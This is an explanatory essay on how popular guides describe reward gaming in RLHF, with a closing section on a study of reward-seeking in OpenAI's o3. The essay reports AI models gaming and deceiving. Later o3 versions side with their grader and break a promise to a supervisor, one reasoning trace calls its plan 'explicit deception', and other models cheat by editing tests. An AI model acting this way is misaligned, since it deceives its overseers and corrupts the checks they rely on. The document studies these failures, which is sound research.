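| Gibberish | 0 | 100 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

The correct score ranks the cheerful text highest. Reversing the whole score turns the penalty into a bonus for abandoning normal language, so gibberish scores highest. Reversing the penalty a second time restores it, and the explicit text scores highest. In the video, the Coherence Coach flips twice and returns to normal, while the Values Coach flips once and becomes a "Dark Coach". OpenAI never published the faulty code, so the video's suggestion that someone deleted a minus sign is a guess, though it fits the paper's account.

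The video presents the accident as a failure to specify correctly what the developers wanted, which is true of the code. The reward model correctly predicted that raters would hate explicit text, but the code trained the policy to produce text with the lowest predicted ratings. So the accident wasn't proxy gaming, and a more accurate reward model would only have helped the policy find worse text.

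The remedy therefore differs too. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only afterwards. They suggested borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop the production line, so that any rater could halt a training run that was going wrong.

The video also makes the experiment sound more ambitious than it was. It describes an attempt to give GPT-2 human values, but raters in this task chose the "most positive and happy" of four continuations of a book passage.

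The video leaves out a more relevant example from the same paper, the summarizers that earned high ratings by copying whole sentences. It shows gibberish, which the Coherence Coach would catch, and explicit text produced by a bug, but no fluent text that scores better than it should. The Coherence Coach would let that kind of text through.

### A monster with a smiley face

Chip Huyen's post on RLHF, published in May 2023, assumes no specialist knowledge of language processing or reinforcement learning. It compares the stages of training to a drawing of a monster called a shoggoth. Training on text from the internet produces the monster, training on better examples makes it more presentable, and RLHF adds a smiley face.

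In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a bonus lecture for his course, Lambert traces the history of the drawing. Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, published in 1936, where they are shapeless servants that develop minds of their own and rebel against their creators. In December 2022, a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest drew GPT-3 as a shoggoth, and drew GPT-3 with RLHF as a shoggoth holding a small smiley mask on one tentacle. In February 2023, another user, anthrupad, published the version that Huyen used, which has a label for each training stage. By the end of May, the *New York Times* had written about the drawing.

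The drawing gives a good sense of how large the first stage is relative to the later ones. Huyen notes that the first stage took 98% of the computing power and data for InstructGPT, and that the later stages mostly make existing abilities easier to use.

But the drawing includes no reward model or raters, so it can't show how a policy games either. It also suggests that a fixed, hostile character remains behind the mask, which Lambert treats as an open question. Training might hide an underlying agent, select one of many characters the model can already produce, or build a default character in a system that has no single self. The second possibility is close to Miles's account of ChatGPT as a simulator, and Lambert considers it the closest to his own course.

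The text of Huyen's post explains gaming better than the drawing does. Huyen writes that a policy can exploit mistakenly high scores for unfamiliar replies, and doesn't suggest that those replies must be gibberish. But like the Hugging Face post, Huyen's presents the KL penalty as the answer and doesn't explain what the penalty misses.

Huyen nearly raises the problem of gaming the raters in a passage on made-up facts. InstructGPT made up more facts after RLHF than after the previous stage, yet raters preferred it overall. Huyen treats this as a puzzle about whether RLHF reduces false statements. It is also a case of a model becoming more popular with raters while getting worse at something they were supposed to value, although they may simply have cared more about its other improvements.

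The post also shows how much raters' choices can differ from a reader's. In an example from Anthropic's data, someone asks how to get a dog high. Raters chose the reply "I'm not sure what you mean by that." Huyen preferred the rejected reply, which explained why getting a dog high was a bad idea. Huyen had also drafted a section on biases in human preferences and other limitations, but left it for another post because this one was already long.

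### The vibe check

*RLHF is just barely RL*, an August 2024 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, focuses on the limits of reward models. Karpathy imagines using RLHF to train AlphaGo, which actually learned from winning and losing. People would pick the board position they liked better from each pair, and a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 choices.

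Karpathy gives two reasons why this would fail. People's impressions of a position can be wrong, and training would find strange positions that the reward model scores highly by chance. These two reasons separate gaming the raters from gaming the reward model more clearly than the coach story does.

Karpathy considers the reward model's errors by far the worse of the two problems, which is doubtful for chatbots. His post's example is a policy that answers many prompts with "The the the the the the", and a developer would notice that almost immediately. By contrast, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o because it had done well in tests and trial users had liked it.

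A reward model's own errors can also favour readable text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured the correlation between superficial features, such as verbosity, and which reply was chosen. It averaged 0.36 for trained reward models and −0.12 for people. A policy could exploit that difference by padding its answers, without writing anything strange.

Developers can add nonsense replies to the training data with low scores, but Karpathy expects the policy to find new ones each time. Developers therefore stop training the policy after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. The follow-up study on Atari games was more encouraging, since it found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only where researchers had stopped collecting feedback. That result may not apply to chatbots, because there are far more possible texts than situations in an Atari game.

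Despite these objections, Karpathy considers RLHF useful for much the same reason as Leike does. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick the best of several.

Karpathy repeated the argument in a February 2025 video, *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, using jokes about pelicans as the example. Training might take 1,000 updates, each with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 jokes per prompt, which adds up to a billion scores. People can't rate that many jokes, but they could rank 5,000, and a reward model could learn to imitate their judgments. The jokes improve for a few hundred updates and then collapse into "the the the", which the hypothetical reward model gives a perfect score. Karpathy calls the reward model a lossy simulation of people, which is the same idea as the vibe check in more technical language.

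One claim in the 2024 post is out of date. Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. In December 2025, Karpathy described training on automatically checkable rewards, such as those for mathematics and programming puzzles, as a major new stage that had emerged that year. The 2024 post also called the reward in a game like Go impossible to game, while the 2025 video described checkable answers only as very difficult to game.

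IBM's video *RLHF* also warns that a model may end up "outputting gibberish in an effort to game the reward system". The video's remedy is PPO, a training algorithm that limits the size of each update, although many small updates can still move the model far from where it started.

### How courses combined the guides

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, assigned the Hugging Face post after the video about the coaches. It asked readers to work out which parts of the technical description matched the "values coach" and the "coherence coach".

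This exercise is useful because students have to connect a story they remember to a formula they might otherwise skip. But both sources use gibberish as their example of gaming, so a student could match every part correctly and still not learn that gaming can also produce readable text.

Richard Ngo, who designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, revised its wording about deception after a reader pointed out an ambiguity. The course had described the policy behind the robot hand as learning to deceive the person judging it, and the overtrained summarizer as learning to "deceive" its reward model. Ngo changed the text to say that the robot hand's behaviour "misled" the evaluator and that the reward model "misclassified" the summarizer's behaviour. He added that deliberate deception was probably beyond the systems of the time.

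The new wording describes what happened without attributing a motive to the policy. Ngo also planned to explain more clearly how deliberate deception differs from behaviour that training reinforces because it leads people to make mistakes.

### Gaming without an aim

The gullible coach and IBM's "effort to game" both suggest a pupil who sets out to trick a teacher. Training can produce the same result without anything resembling a plan. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that achieves the best possible training score under a KL penalty:

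probability of a reply ∝ its probability under the original model × e^(reward / weight)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the original model flatters the user in 5% of its replies and answers plainly in the rest, and the reward model gives flattery one extra point. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, which raises flattery's share of replies to 28%. With a weight of 0.2, the factor is about 148 and the share rises to 89%. Apart from the penalty weight, the calculation uses only how often the original model flattered and how well flattery scores, so it would give the same answer for a policy that contained no information about raters or reward models.

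Ziegler and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the copying in their summaries. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences before any training on human choices, and the copied sentences were accurate, so training reinforced the copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries for each model from each of two data sets. The original model produced 6 accurate summaries on both, while the trained model produced 26 and 29.

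That explains the gain in accuracy, but not why raters preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people. The researchers attributed this preference to the raters' habit of checking for copying. Even a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the trained model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news articles. The baseline wasn't trained on the raters' choices, so its success can't have come from learning to fool them.

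### Siding with the grader

The picture of a scheming pupil could still fit some systems. A capable model might learn what its grader rewards and adjust its behaviour accordingly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from merely behaving in ways that earn high rewards, which a model can do without representing the grader. A grader here is any automatic process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model or a set of software tests.

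Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models had learned about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a list in code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies wrote lists in the style attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader.

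The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the models couldn't copy an example. They always set two parties against each other because in early tests, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but on three of the four evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

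They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each, covering three coding habits and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. This increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

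Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. The large change therefore came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership preferred task completion in those same documents. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify records.

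The method also gave the expected result for models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. In one test of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points before the training and 15 after.

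These results support the image of the scheming pupil more strongly than the robot hand or the copied summaries do, because the model's behaviour changed with what it had learned about the grader. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late version called its plan to break the promise "explicit deception" in its written reasoning, then carried it out. But researchers can't use this method to tell whether a model treats approval as a goal in itself or as a means to something else.

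The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also didn't check broadly whether the invented documents had changed the models in other ways. The run included no safety training, and the documents described an automatic grader for code, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on a reward model of people's choices has the same effect.
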